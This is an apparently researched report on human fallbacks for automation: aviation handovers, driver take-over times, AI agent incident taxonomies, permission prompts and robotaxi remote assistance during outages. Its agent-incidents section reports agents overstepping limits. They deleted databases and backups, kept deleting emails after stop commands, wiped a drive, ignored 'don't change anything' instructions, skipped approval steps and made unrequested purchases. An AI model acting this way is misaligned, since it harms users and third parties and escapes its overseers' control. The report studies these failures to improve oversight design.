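A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up, and a pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but this pilot kept raising it. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

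About a minute after the disconnection, the original fault had cleared and all the speed displays agreed again, but by then the plane was stalling. The captain returned from a rest break about half a minute later. At almost the same time, the speed readings became invalid again and the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The recording ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and nobody survived.

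According to FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*, BEA attributed the excessive control inputs to the startle effect and emotional shock of the disconnection. A lack of training in the delicate handling a plane needs at high altitude made matters worse. AVweb quotes a further conclusion that the crew's failed attempts to understand the situation and the breakdown of their cooperation "fed on each other".

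The two co-pilots had about 2,900 and 6,500 flying hours, and both had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. They had not trained to fly manually at high altitude, though. Practice without automation therefore has to resemble the conditions in which people will need it. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. For extreme situations, she recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses.

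Regular practice without automation has a drawback when the automation does the job better. Doctors who do one examination in ten without AI may keep their skills, but the patients they examine that way miss any benefit from the tool. Practising in a simulator avoids this problem, but few car owners will ever use one.

### How far a car travels during a handover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, that measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 83 metres. Averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

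The table shows how some of these conditions changed the average time within the same studies, with the equivalent distance at 110 km/h.

| Condition | Change in time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Holding a phone or other device** | +1.33 s | +41 m |
| **Eyes closed beforehand** | +1.19 s | +36 m |
| **Other traffic nearby** | +0.49 s | +15 m |
| **A request to take control, compared with none** | −0.58 s | −18 m |
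| **Second handover in the experiment** | −1.00 s | −31 m |
| **A sound, compared with only a visual signal** | −1.41 s | −43 m |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The gain at the second handover suggests that even one rehearsal helps, although those drivers may have been expecting another handover. Estimates of how much a warning helps vary widely. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, puts the reduction in take-over time at 64.7%, far more than the 0.58 seconds in the table.

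Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time available. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A driver may therefore respond slowly because they checked the mirrors first, or quickly because they swerved in panic.

These averages are a poor basis for deciding how much time drivers need to take control safely, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

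The first press of the brake or a button is also only the fourth of the five steps. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured stabilisation separately in 540 handovers. On average, drivers took 3.12 seconds to press a button to take control, then another 3.89 seconds to stabilise the car. A car at 110 km/h travels about 214 metres in that total time. The slowest driver took 21.2 seconds to stabilise the car after pressing the button.

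Earlier warnings would help many drivers. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take control, which some studies suggest is too little. Recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds, and on average they left drivers 6 seconds to spare after their first response.

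If a warning comes very early, the driver sees nothing wrong and may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long the driver will need to take control and add a margin. A driver holding a phone would get an earlier warning than one watching the road. But the prediction could be wrong, and researchers have not established how large the margin should be.

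The car also has to detect the problem in advance. A map can show the end of a motorway several kilometres ahead, but to give a 15-second warning of a fallen load at 110 km/h, the car would have to detect the load from 458 metres away. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars prompted the driver to take control only about half a second before they left their lane. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 15 metres in that time.

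Sometimes no realistic warning is enough. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. Other researchers found cases in which drivers almost never stabilised the car, and recommended that the car stop by itself without asking the driver. This recommendation agrees with Bainbridge's view that very fast failures need an automatic response.

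### Twelve ways that people and agents fail together

People face similar problems with software agents, but an agent may complete hundreds of steps before anyone checks on it. Wang and colleagues found their 695 incidents by searching two public databases, and they counted simple chatbots and voice assistants as agents.

They classified 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead, and people only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. The researchers then sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes. An incident can have more than one mode, so the numbers below add up to more than 695.

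| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unclear role** | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| **Unclear provenance** | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| **Limited visibility** | Users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 |
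| **Insufficient control** | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| **Boundary violation** | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| **Undetected failure** | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 114 | 38 |
| **No time to intervene** | People can see the failure but cannot act before it takes effect | 6 | 54 |
| **Failed stop or handover** | An attempt to stop the agent or give a person control does not work | 25 | 17 |
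| **No effective repair** | People cannot undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| **Behavioural drift** | The agent gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| **Overextended authority** | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| **Unhealthy dependency** | People rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed themselves | 49 | 5 |

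The first five failures occur while the agent is working. The next four concern what people can do after an error, and each needs a different remedy. The last three develop over time.

People cannot take control if they do not know the system has failed. Lovable, a tool that builds websites from written requests, produced an access check that blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A stop button would not have helped, but a test with an unauthorised account could have revealed the problem.

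Some failures happen too fast for people to stop them, even when they can see what is happening. For example, a coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete live data. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion, however slowly the staff reacted.

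In a failed stop, people have time to act but the control does not work. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, begin deleting her emails in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept deleting them until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. A stop control needs to act on the program directly instead of sending the agent another message.

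Stopping an agent after it has acted is too late if the damage cannot be repaired. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear the temporary files of one project, but it deleted everything on a section of the hard drive. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed.

Wang and colleagues warn that they counted reported incidents, not how often each failure happens in use. Of the 60 incidents with no time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy, which makes sense because an agent that works alone can finish an action before its user looks. But nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, and the databases favour severe cases and English-language news. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so differences between old and new products affect comparisons between autonomy levels.

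The search also missed some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 database entries it had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the categories seem more reliable than the counts.

The same model can fail differently depending on how much it is allowed to do between check-ins. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, the same misunderstanding would have led to a list of eggs instead of a purchase.

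### Approving without reading

Many developers respond to such incidents by making the agent ask for permission before it acts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless.

If one request in 200 is harmful and a programmer receives 30 a day, a harmful one comes about once a week. A programmer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.5% of the time and gets almost no feedback that would encourage more care. To find out whether people read the requests, developers would need to know how many harmful ones people approve.

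One way to measure how well people take control is to add harmless test requests that a careful reader should refuse. Airport security uses a similar method, adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Developers could reduce that risk by telling the user immediately after each test that it was a test.

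Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to supervising. This may suit a programmer who is watching closely, but a supervisor faces the limits on attention that Bainbridge described and cannot interrupt a nine-second deletion in time.

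Asking less often is a more promising remedy. A sandbox confines an agent to certain folders and websites, where it can work freely and must ask permission only to go beyond them. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. Anthropic did not show that people read the remaining requests more carefully, though they have more time to do so.

Each approval request should also include enough information for the user to decide. A user can't judge much from "Run the clean-up script?", but the Meta director might have refused if asked "Permanently delete 212 emails, including 40 from this week?" Even clear requests don't protect against actions that happen without one. Wang and colleagues found cases where the agent skipped the approval step, and others where the one operation that mattered had no approval step.

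### Making actions reversible

If people can undo an action, they don't have to catch a mistake within seconds. An email program can hold deleted messages for 30 days, and a coding agent can work on a copy of the files until its user accepts the changes. People can then review what the system did instead of a prediction of what it will do.

Designers have to build in a way to undo the agent's actions beforehand. An undo button is useless if the agent has deleted the only copy, so the agent must not have permission to empty the recycle bin or delete the backups. As with spending limits, a written instruction is not enough. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's database even though the founder had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

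Even when an action is reversible, someone has to notice the error before it can be undone. If an agent changes the wrong figure in a spreadsheet and nobody looks for two months, a 30-day version history will not help, and other people may have based decisions on the figure. A short summary of the agent's changes, with the largest and most unusual first, would make such errors easier to find.

Agents could send far fewer approval requests if they asked only about actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8% of the actions in a large sample of agents' work were irreversible, which would mean about eight requests for every 1,000 actions. The estimate relied on a model to classify the actions, and a deletion misclassified as reversible would go ahead without approval.

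An agent can treat an irreversible action as minor. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list to test what it could do. When asked to reverse this, it replied that it could not put the member back. That member had never used the agent and could not have stopped it.

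## What happens when many systems need help at once?

A driver at the wheel or a programmer approving an AI's commands looks after one system. A robotaxi company can't afford a helper for every car, because that would cost about as much as a driver in each one. Instead, it employs a small staff who help the cars in turn, which works only while few cars need help at once.

### From the car's question to the helper's answer

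In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. The replies include Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), about driverless lorries, and letters from Waymo, Tesla and the robotaxi company Zoox. Waymo's letter describes how remote assistance works:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request, sometimes even when its software is confident enough to continue alone.
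2. Waymo's system gives the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene. At Zoox, the helper gets what the car sees and hears, and also what the software intends to do next.
4. The agent answers a question, such as whether anyone is still in the car, or suggests a path around an obstacle.
5. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent proposed a path back into traffic, and the car waited until a cyclist had passed.

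The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent can then help another car. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

The software keeps driving while a remote agent advises it, so in principle it can ignore bad advice, and every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its software would. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites a case that casts doubt on this. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but when it requests help because its own software is uncertain, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

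### Delays and lost signals

Tesla also allows remote driving, but only as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to get it out of a dangerous position. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training.

A remote driver faces two delays, one while the video arrives and another while the command returns. Suppose each is 150 milliseconds, Waymo's median delay to its US centres. Even if the driver reacted instantly, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 4 metres before it could respond to what the driver saw. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it would travel 1.3 metres.

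The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It criticises Waymo's longer median delay to agents abroad, which is 250 milliseconds, but concedes that nobody has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. An extra tenth of a second should matter little to an agent who studies a scene for several seconds, as long as the car rechecks the advice before acting.

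If the signal fails, a remotely driven car loses its driver and must immediately stop or drive itself. A car with remote assistance is still driven by its own software. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Waymo and Zoox also design their cars to pull over if they lose contact. But if a car is still connected and all the staff are busy, it may simply wait in the road for its turn.

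### How many cars share a helper?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The 70 include a US-based team that handles collisions and deals with the police, so fewer were available for ordinary questions.

If all 3,000 Waymo cars were on the road, 70 agents could give each car at most 84 seconds of attention an hour. Human Progress is therefore right that the cars are not "just remote-controlled cars". By November the fleet had grown to 4,488, but Waymo keeps its official ratio of agents to cars confidential, so it is unclear whether the number of agents grew too.

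Tesla has remote assistance centres in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California. The Palo Alto centre is a backup for its Austin service. Tesla did not give Markey staff numbers or a ratio.

Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule. Wang Haojun of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai called the remote assistance ratio one of the keys to large-scale service, according to the investment site Longport, but he did not give Pony.ai's own ratio. The company aimed to have more than 3,000 robotaxis in over 20 cities by the end of 2026.

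All seven American companies also refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles send requests for help. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out whether the companies have enough staff.

### Why waits grow before every helper is busy

As a made-up example, suppose 3,000 cars each need help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. That makes 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, of work every hour, so on average 25 helpers are busy.

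Now suppose a power cut makes 1,000 of those cars ask for help every five minutes, and each request takes a helper one minute. That creates 12,000 requests and 200 hours of work every hour, so those cars alone need 200 helpers. The other 2,000 cars still need about 17.

Even on the ordinary day, 25 helpers would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. The table uses a standard formula from A. K. Erlang, an engineer who studied telephone exchanges. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length around the 30-second average.

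| Helpers on duty | Share of time each is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **35** | 71% | 4% | 0.1 seconds |
| **30** | 83% | 25% | 1.5 seconds |
| **28** | 89% | 46% | 4.6 seconds |
| **26** | 96% | 78% | 23 seconds |
| **25** | 100% | All, eventually | Grows without limit |

Cutting the staff from 30 helpers to 26, a 13% reduction, makes the average wait about 16 times as long, because a small surplus of staff clears a backlog slowly. Suppose a burst of requests leaves 20 cars waiting. With 35 helpers, ten more than the average workload requires, the queue clears in about a minute. With 26, only one more than required, it takes about ten minutes, and another burst will probably come before then.

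In the power cut, most of the cars would soon be waiting for help. Suppose 50 helpers serve the 1,000 affected cars. They can answer 50 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It spends one of those minutes getting help, four driving and 15 waiting. At any moment, about 750 cars are waiting, although none of them has broken down.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. About 130,000 customers lost electricity and traffic lights went dark at major junctions, according to Mijares Torres (2025) in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*. Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a timeline.

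Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They reached the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to their depot because some of its own facilities had lost power. In some cases, a car at a dark signal sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited until it got an answer. At about 5 p.m., these requests rose far above their usual volume and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

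Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the regulator's rules count as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, about two per car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

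SFCTA reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff and emergency crews also had trouble reaching Waymo, which in one case took almost an hour to respond.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the confirmation checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and that the checks had worked in smaller outages. It adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The timeline supports this view. A check that delays one car by a few seconds is sensible, but Waymo had not prepared for hundreds of cars requesting confirmation at once.

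Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, citing trade secrets, would not say at a January hearing how many cars had stalled. The company released the count of stops three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March it still declined to say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark part of a city as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also gave its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

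### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., and nobody was injured, according to Caixin Global (2026). But Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

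In San Francisco the cars could still drive but there were too few people to answer their requests for help, whereas in Wuhan the cars could not move. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that a fault in cloud communication or in the software had triggered a "safe stop" across the Wuhan fleet. That would make the incident a common-cause failure, but investigators had not yet established the cause.

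Passengers also had trouble reaching human help. One spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Calls to the number on the rear-seat screen disconnected automatically, but the passenger eventually got through on another line. If the fault cut the cars' connection, having more remote assistants would have done little to help.

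### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy is to let cars cross junctions with failed traffic lights without confirmation, which reduces the work instead of adding helpers. In the hypothetical power cut, the 1,000 cars would need 40 helpers instead of 200 if each car requested help only once every 25 minutes.

Some of the cars' requests for confirmation were worth making, so letting cars cross dark junctions without asking is risky. In a power cut, police officers direct traffic at some of these junctions, as they did in San Francisco. One of Waymo's November recalls concerned cars that, according to CarScoops, "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals". Nothing suggests that the change after the power cut caused this problem, but cars that cross dark junctions on their own will encounter such officers. It would be safer to let cars skip the confirmation check only where they detect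 nobody directing traffic.

If a car's request for help goes unanswered for a minute, the car could also treat this as a lost connection and look for somewhere to pull over instead of waiting in the road. Free kerb space may be scarce, though, when hundreds of cars need it.

### Deciding who gets help first

Ranking requests by urgency can shorten the wait for the cases that matter most, though it does not shorten the total queue. With 50 helpers on one-minute calls, somebody finishes a call every 1.2 seconds on average, so a car blocking an ambulance could get help almost immediately if its request went to the front. But the company has to know that the request is urgent. The car may not recognise that it is blocking an ambulance, and the ambulance crew may be waiting on the company's hotline.

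A company can also choose which helper gets which request. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested this with a nursing robot that fetched medicines from shelves. One person worked beside the robot and another supervised it through a screen. When the robot needed help, their program, ARFA, gave each person a score and sent the problem to the one with the higher score:

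score = match × (reward − workload)

The match is a score from 0 to 1 that compares the physical effort, thinking and speed the problem requires with the program's estimate of the person's abilities. The reward is higher for people who have solved past problems quickly, especially if the new problem is urgent. The workload is the person's share of all the repair time so far. After each repair, the program updates its estimates.

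Suppose the person beside the robot is a perfect match for a problem (1) and has a reward of 0.85, but has done 70% of the repair work. That person scores 1 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.15. The remote operator is a weaker match (0.8) with a reward of 0.68, but has done only 30% of the work. The operator scores 0.8 × (0.68 − 0.30) ≈ 0.30 and so gets the problem.

Genua and colleagues compared ARFA with random assignment in ten pairs of volunteers, who solved Sudoku puzzles when they were not helping the robot. With ARFA, the pairs solved 85% of the robot's problems within the time limit, up from 69% with random assignment, and the total time the robot spent waiting for repairs fell from 313 to 258 seconds. The gap between the two people's repair times shrank from 132 to 34 seconds, and they solved puzzles just as fast.

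Random assignment is an easy baseline to beat because it sometimes assigns a remote operator a problem that only somebody in the room can fix, such as moving an object too large for the robot to grasp. A fixed rule that sent physical problems to the person in the room might have achieved much of the gain. The experiment also used only one robot, so it did not test what happens when requests pile up. The researchers note that the program does not model fatigue and handles only types of problem they defined in advance.

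Matching requests to specialists can lengthen the queue if too few helpers belong to more than one group. In the earlier table, cars waited 1.5 seconds on average for a pool of 30 helpers. If the company split the helpers into three groups of ten, each answering only its own third of the requests, the average wait would rise to about 9 seconds, because cars would queue for one group while helpers in another sat idle. Waymo's certificates create this risk unless many agents hold several.

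### More people or fewer cars

A company that normally has 30 helpers on duty would need about 190 more for the hypothetical power cut. Paying them to sit idle all year would be expensive, but the company could keep trained staff on call if they had enough warning. In San Francisco, about five hours passed between the first traffic signals going dark and the overload. An alert based on the number of dark signals would have warned staff earlier than Waymo's new one, which responds to a rise in requests. Waymo can move work between its four sites, which protects it if one site fails but does not add helpers.

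Some cars need help from a person at the scene. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles, but the company and San Francisco officials now agree that it relies on them too much. Assuming, for illustration, that each of the 63 retrievals took half an hour, ten company crews could have finished in a little over three hours, provided they could get through the traffic. Remote driving could clear a lane sooner if the connection held. Aurora has chosen not to use remote driving, so that neither its staff nor an intruder can steer a lorry from a distance.

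Limiting the number of cars reduces the demand for every kind of help. In the hypothetical power cut, 50 helpers could serve at most 250 cars without a growing queue. A permanent limit that low would leave most of the fleet idle on ordinary days, so it makes more sense to vary the limit with conditions. Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. But cars already on the road must return through the same dark junctions, so the company has to reduce the number of cars before the queue forms.

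Regulators can also impose limits. After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). A freeze keeps the problem from growing, but it doesn't address the cars already in service.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the power cut, since the mobile network might fail along with the traffic lights. A company could provide part of the proof with two drills, one that sends its staff several hundred simulated requests at once and one that cuts off a group of test cars from the staff.

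## When does a human fallback make the whole safer?

A robotaxi company that passed both earthquake drills would have shown that its staff can answer in time and that its cars can cope without them, but not that those answers are right. A quick wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, as when a remote agent's mistake led a Waymo car to pass a school bus illegally.

### Failures that get past both

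An AI failure goes uncorrected only if the person misses it too:

P(uncorrected failure) = P(AI fails) × P(person misses it, given that the AI has failed)

Suppose the AI fails once in 1,000 cases. If the person misses 1% of those failures, one case in 100,000 ends in an uncorrected failure. If the person misses half of them, one case in 2,000 does, which is 50 times as many with the same AI.

The second factor can be much higher than the person's usual error rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI tool gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, a designer who assumed that radiologists miss 20% of its errors would expect one uncorrected error in 5,000 cases. The miss rates from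 the experiment would give one in about 1,250 to 1,800.

A better AI can also make the person less careful. The same paper cites a 2022 study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool read applications less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Suppose developers cut an AI's failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but its supervisor, who now rarely sees a failure, misses 50% of them instead of 5%. The rate of uncorrected failures stays at 1 in 2,000.

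The formula leaves out that people sometimes override a machine that was right. If the AI gets 100 of 100,000 cases wrong, a person who corrects 99 of those errors but also spoils one in 1,000 of the correct results adds about 100 new errors, so the total rises from 100 to about 101. A needless stop usually does less harm than a missed pedestrian, so this person may still be worth having. But the more reliable the AI is, the fewer needless corrections it takes to cancel the benefit.

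### What makes the person a separate safeguard

Two steering computers that share a power supply tend to fail together, and a person can depend on the machine in similar ways.

The person acting as the fallback needs information that does not come from the system, such as a view of the road rather than the speed limit on the car's screen. They also need separate controls, because a stop message works only if the agent obeys it. Even then, they need enough time to use both and recent practice doing the task by hand.

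People may also stop using the separate information they have. In April 2025, AI scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground flagged two men for a search, but staff did not check them with a metal detector, and both carried guns into the stadium. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues suggest in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that the staff may have been tired and may have lost faith in a scanner that kept flagging harmless people.

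By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 300 AI failures, all of them caught, to be 95% confident that its staff miss fewer than 1%. If the AI fails once in 1,000 cases, that would take about 300,000 cases, so testers would have to plant most of the failures.

### The case for keeping a person

People apply general knowledge to situations that no developer foresaw. A remote assistant needs no training on bags to know that an empty one in the road is harmless. Because this knowledge comes from ordinary life, its gaps are unlikely to match those in the AI's training data. Under the formula, this kind of independence makes the whole system safer.

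The same difference protects against attacks. As Danks noted, tricks that fool image classifiers rarely fool people, so an attacker would have to fool the classifier and the person at once.

A person can also have the authority to stop a task that is going to plan. For example, an airline manager might halt automatic rebooking during a disaster because the rules, though correctly applied, are separating children from their parents. Chiodo and colleagues point out that designers often bring people in for questions of value, whose answers a programmer could not write down in advance. They cite four conditions for effective oversight: the person must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve.

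Finally, a person can be accountable. Someone refused a loan can ask a bank employee for reasons and appeal to that employee's manager, and a court can question both under oath. An employee who expects to explain a refusal has a reason to examine it, though accountability doesn't by itself make the decision more accurate.

### The case for a machine fallback

People can be slow to respond, and organisations can make them slower. When fire broke out in the attic of Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019, the detection system worked. According to Chiodo and colleagues, it sent the word "fire", without an exact location, to an employee on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who did not answer at first. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

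The human check was there to prevent false callouts, which waste a fire crew's time. Connecting the alarm directly to the fire brigade would have caused more false callouts, but it would have avoided the delay when the person checking got lost on the stairs.

On the road, a person may not have time to check. Drivers in one study needed about seven seconds to take control and stabilise the car, whereas a computer can start braking in a fraction of a second. A machine fallback can also be much simpler than the system it protects, and engineers can test it thousands of times. But it has to be independent of that system. Cruise's automatic pullover dragged a pedestrian because it relied on the same incorrect interpretation of the scene as the rest of the software.

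Another argument is that the human may take the blame when the automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its maker at the person's expense.

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is a common example of blame falling on the human supervisor. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator, who had been watching television, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on her. That overstates the case, because Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash. The official investigation also criticised Uber's safety decisions. A company has less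 reason to improve such decisions if it can leave the blame with a supervisor.

Each argument is strongest in different circumstances. Only a machine can respond half a second before a crash, but a person with ten minutes to consider an unfamiliar request may well do better than any automatic rule. Many systems can use both, with the machine stopping first and a person then deciding what to do.

### Do people and AI do better together?

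*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). This pattern fits the effect of needless corrections, since the better partner has more right answers for the other to change to wrong ones.

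*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, a sign that newer systems might be different. But the loss returned in their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it.

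Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the 2024 result, so the two analyses do not show that the loss has grown.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This supports fallbacks in which the system passes selected cases to a person, and counts against having a person review every answer. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

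Neither analysis directly measures how well people work as a fallback. Most of the outcomes are average scores, which can fall slightly even if the person prevents a rare disaster. The benchmark is also demanding, because an employer doesn't always know in advance whether the person or the AI will be better at a task.

*Confirmation bias* cites a more direct test of whether general knowledge helps in new situations. In a 2021 study, teams of people and AI did not beat the AI alone on cases unlike its training data. But the tasks included predicting whether defendants would reoffend, which people also do badly, so the result is weak evidence about whether a person can recognise an empty bag.

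### What driverless crash rates show

Driverless cars provide a different kind of evidence, because nobody is at the wheel ready to take over. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the company's 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with the records of human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from roughly 85% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the bottom of the range.

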